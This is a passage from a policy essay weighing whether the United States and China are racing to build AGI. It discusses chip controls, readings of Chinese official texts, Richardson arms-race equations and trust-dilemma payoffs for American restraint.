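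By that standard, the chip controls are much more open to criticism than the White House reports, because officials designed the controls to hurt Chinese capabilities and must have expected a response. Whether they had a less alarming alternative is a separate question. The same standard applies to Beijing. Its policy of military-civil fusion deliberately mixed civilian and military research, which made Chinese intentions harder to read, and Chinese officials could have foreseen how that would look from Washington.

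### Doubts that there is a single race

The earliest academic warning about race language came soon after the language itself. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, drafted by November 2017, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both talking about a race and having one. They warned that a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. Talk alone can have some of these effects, because a laboratory that believes it is in a race treats testing as lost time, and a government that believes its rival is racing will see an ordinary research budget as a threat. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what AI researchers could do about this and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

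The 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks" said that the rhetoric of a race reflected "real shifts in strategy". One of its examples was China's announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI.

By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone much further. In the paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", he argued that the story of America and China racing to dominate the world "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his reasoning at length. He wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story. Many of those who do promote it, he argued, stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation, and the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

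He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the Chinese evidence in The Wire China. Most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Beijing wanted AI to bring growth that did not depend on cheap exports.

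Other evidence also suggests that China had no serious state programme for AGI. Transformer reports no concerted move by Beijing to pool the country's computing power, which such a programme would need. Zhipu, a leading Chinese start-up, had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only as something whose "development paths" China will explore. In May 2025 AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, recounted that an audience member at an event on Chinese competition had asked how Xi could tolerate even a small American lead if he believed what American laboratories were saying about AGI. The simplest answer is that Xi did not believe what the laboratories were saying.

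The argument from motive is weaker than the rest. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the literature, found that many critics make the same complaint, that Cold War comparisons exaggerate Chinese abilities and serve technology firms and defence contractors. OpenAI certainly found China useful, mentioning it more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan. But a company can also profit from a story that is true. Transformer's article also gives Ó hÉigeartaigh's view little independent support, because it is based largely on a paper that its writer and its editor had written with him.

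Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is strongest on AGI. In June 2026 Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at Brookings, said that the Chinese were "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they took AI very seriously but mainly wanted to put it into factories, schools, hospitals and drug research. In testimony that Brookings published the same year, Chan described China as running several races at once, in efficient models, adoption and machines such as robots. He attributed this to both Beijing's priorities and a shortage of computing power and capital. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, which no Chinese company could match.

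The chip shortage weakens the case that China has rejected the AGI race. Chinese companies may say they prefer to concentrate on cheap models only because they lack the chips to pursue AGI. If so, they might turn towards AGI once they had enough.

Edelman agreed with Chan that the idea of a race was too simple, but disagreed that it was mainly American. He said American officials use it to justify policies they want for other reasons. In China, he said, a race was "more baked into the dynamic", because the country had a political and economic need for one. His position is nearly the opposite of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, though both are sceptical of American rhetoric.

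A month later, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Chan spoke of "a contest between nations over global power and influence". This is consistent with his earlier remarks, because two countries can compete for influence through AI without pursuing the same goal. The armed forces may be a separate case. In his interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre called the military contest an "adoption competition".

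The two governments' beliefs also matter, because if both become convinced that they are in a race, they will soon behave as if they were, regardless of who first made the story up. When Sinica Podcast asked a panel in 2026 about technological rivalry between the two countries, one answer was "yes, because both sides believe it is".

### China as a competitor for leadership

Other analysts think China is clearly competing to lead and would do so whatever Washington said. They can cite Chinese official texts. In 2017 the State Council promised a first-mover advantage and wrote that China's AI theory, technology and applications should reach a world-leading level by 2030. In October 2018, four years before the US chip controls, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, that AI would help China win the initiative in global technological competition.

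Translation explains only some of the disagreement. Siegel noted that Chinese has no word for "the" or "a", so the plan's best-known goal could mean becoming the world's primary centre of AI innovation or just one of its main centres. She also thought Western readers had mistaken a passage about general-purpose models for a plan to build AGI. Both corrections are useful, but changing the article does not soften the goal of a world-leading level or Xi's remark about global competition.

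Brandon Kirk Williams (2025), then at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *The Washington Quarterly* that Xi had directed the Party to build its economic agenda around dominance. He cited the Party's Third Plenum in 2024, a meeting on long-term economic policy, and the legislature's 2025 session. He thought Beijing wanted AI for a military revolution and deterrence as well as for growth. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke had read the same plenum's resolution as a programme for domestic development, and stressed that it led to a law giving private companies more protection. Both readings are possible, because the Party regards a richer and more self-sufficient China as the basis of its power abroad.

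A writer for the Jamestown Foundation (2025), which publishes research on China, denied that Beijing had chosen adoption over AGI, arguing that the Party wants both and now sees general intelligence as "both attainable and necessary". Some of the evidence is weak. One of the main quotations comes from Wu Yongming, the chief executive of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Wu's company sells AI, and American executives say similar things without committing their government to anything. The Five-Year Plan, written five months later, refers cautiously to exploring paths to general AI, which suggests that the Party had not gone as far as Wu.

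A country can compete for influence through AI without believing in AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di urged Beijing to win foreign markets with open models and low prices before the Americans could. His subtitle, "Encircling the Cities From the Countryside", is Mao Zedong's phrase for taking the poorer areas first. Di is not an official, but Beijing's support for open models and its diplomacy in poorer countries fit his advice quite well.

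The official texts are good evidence that China wants to be among the leaders in AI, and preferably ahead of everyone. They are much weaker evidence that it is racing to AGI. They also do not prove that its effort is independent of US policy, because a country can spend more on an old ambition when it fears a rival.

### Whether American restraint would slow China

The answer depends partly on what "restraint" means. The United States could train new models more slowly, stop talking about dominance or relax its chip controls. Relaxing the controls might calm Beijing but would also give Chinese companies more computing power, so it could speed up Chinese AI even if it ended the race.

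If Washington provoked China, American restraint should lead China to hold back too, at least partly. Richardson's equations show the size of this effect in the earlier example, where two countries that reacted to each other settled at 2 units of arms each. If country A's own push to arm falls from 1 to 0, A settles at 0.67 and B falls to 1.33. B does not disarm completely because it still has its own reasons to arm. If B had not been reacting to A, it would have stayed at 2.

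If China mainly wants to adopt AI, American restraint would do little to slow it, since Chinese hospitals and factories would go on installing AI. But the United States would also lose less by waiting, since nobody would be rushing past it towards AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw this conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They do not think China is bent on racing to superintelligence, but fear that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. They want the United States to work on safety both alone and with China. They also doubt that the United States has consistently behaved like a racer, because it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions.

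Those who think China would compete in any case draw the opposite lesson, that restraint might let China catch up. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and that an American government with such a lead would use it for safety. The second assumption looks particularly doubtful, because a government that has just won a race seldom thinks it should have gone more slowly.

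In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down "complete BS". His confidence seems excessive, since China has never had to choose whether to slow down in response.

Game theory can clarify the disagreement between Graylin and his opponents. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. The table gives invented payoffs for one country; higher numbers are better.

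| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 5 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 3 | 1 |

The trust dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the value of racing while the rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman think that victory would be worth less than shared restraint, because a race brings a risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of damage to democracy at home. With these payoffs, a country in a trust dilemma should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. American restraint could then slow China by raising that estimate in Beijing, but only if Chinese officials could verify it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same restraint would achieve nothing. The game the two governments are playing depends on whether they take the dangers of superintelligence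 seriously, and a leader who regards those dangers as science fiction will see a prisoner's dilemma.

The size of the American lead matters too. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when a country that is behind will use a risky technology before making it safe. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the follower takes the risk sooner, and the danger to both countries falls once it has caught up. The United States and China seem closer to this second situation. Edelman said in June 2026 that estimates of the American lead ranged from three to 18 months. If the model is right, an American pause that let China catch up might reduce the shared danger, although the United States would lose its lead.

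American restraint could also slow China even if Beijing were determined to race regardless. Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models, sometimes by training on their outputs. If American laboratories released new models less often, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and their progress at the frontier would probably slow somewhat, at least until Chinese researchers could take the lead.

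The United States would give up much less by changing its language than by pausing training, and there is a little evidence that the change would help. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at the meeting complained about the plan's opening line on a race for global dominance, because it made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark at one meeting, but the participant described a specific way in which American words could make Chinese AI policy less cautious. The Chinese officials who hear those arguments are best placed to confirm it.
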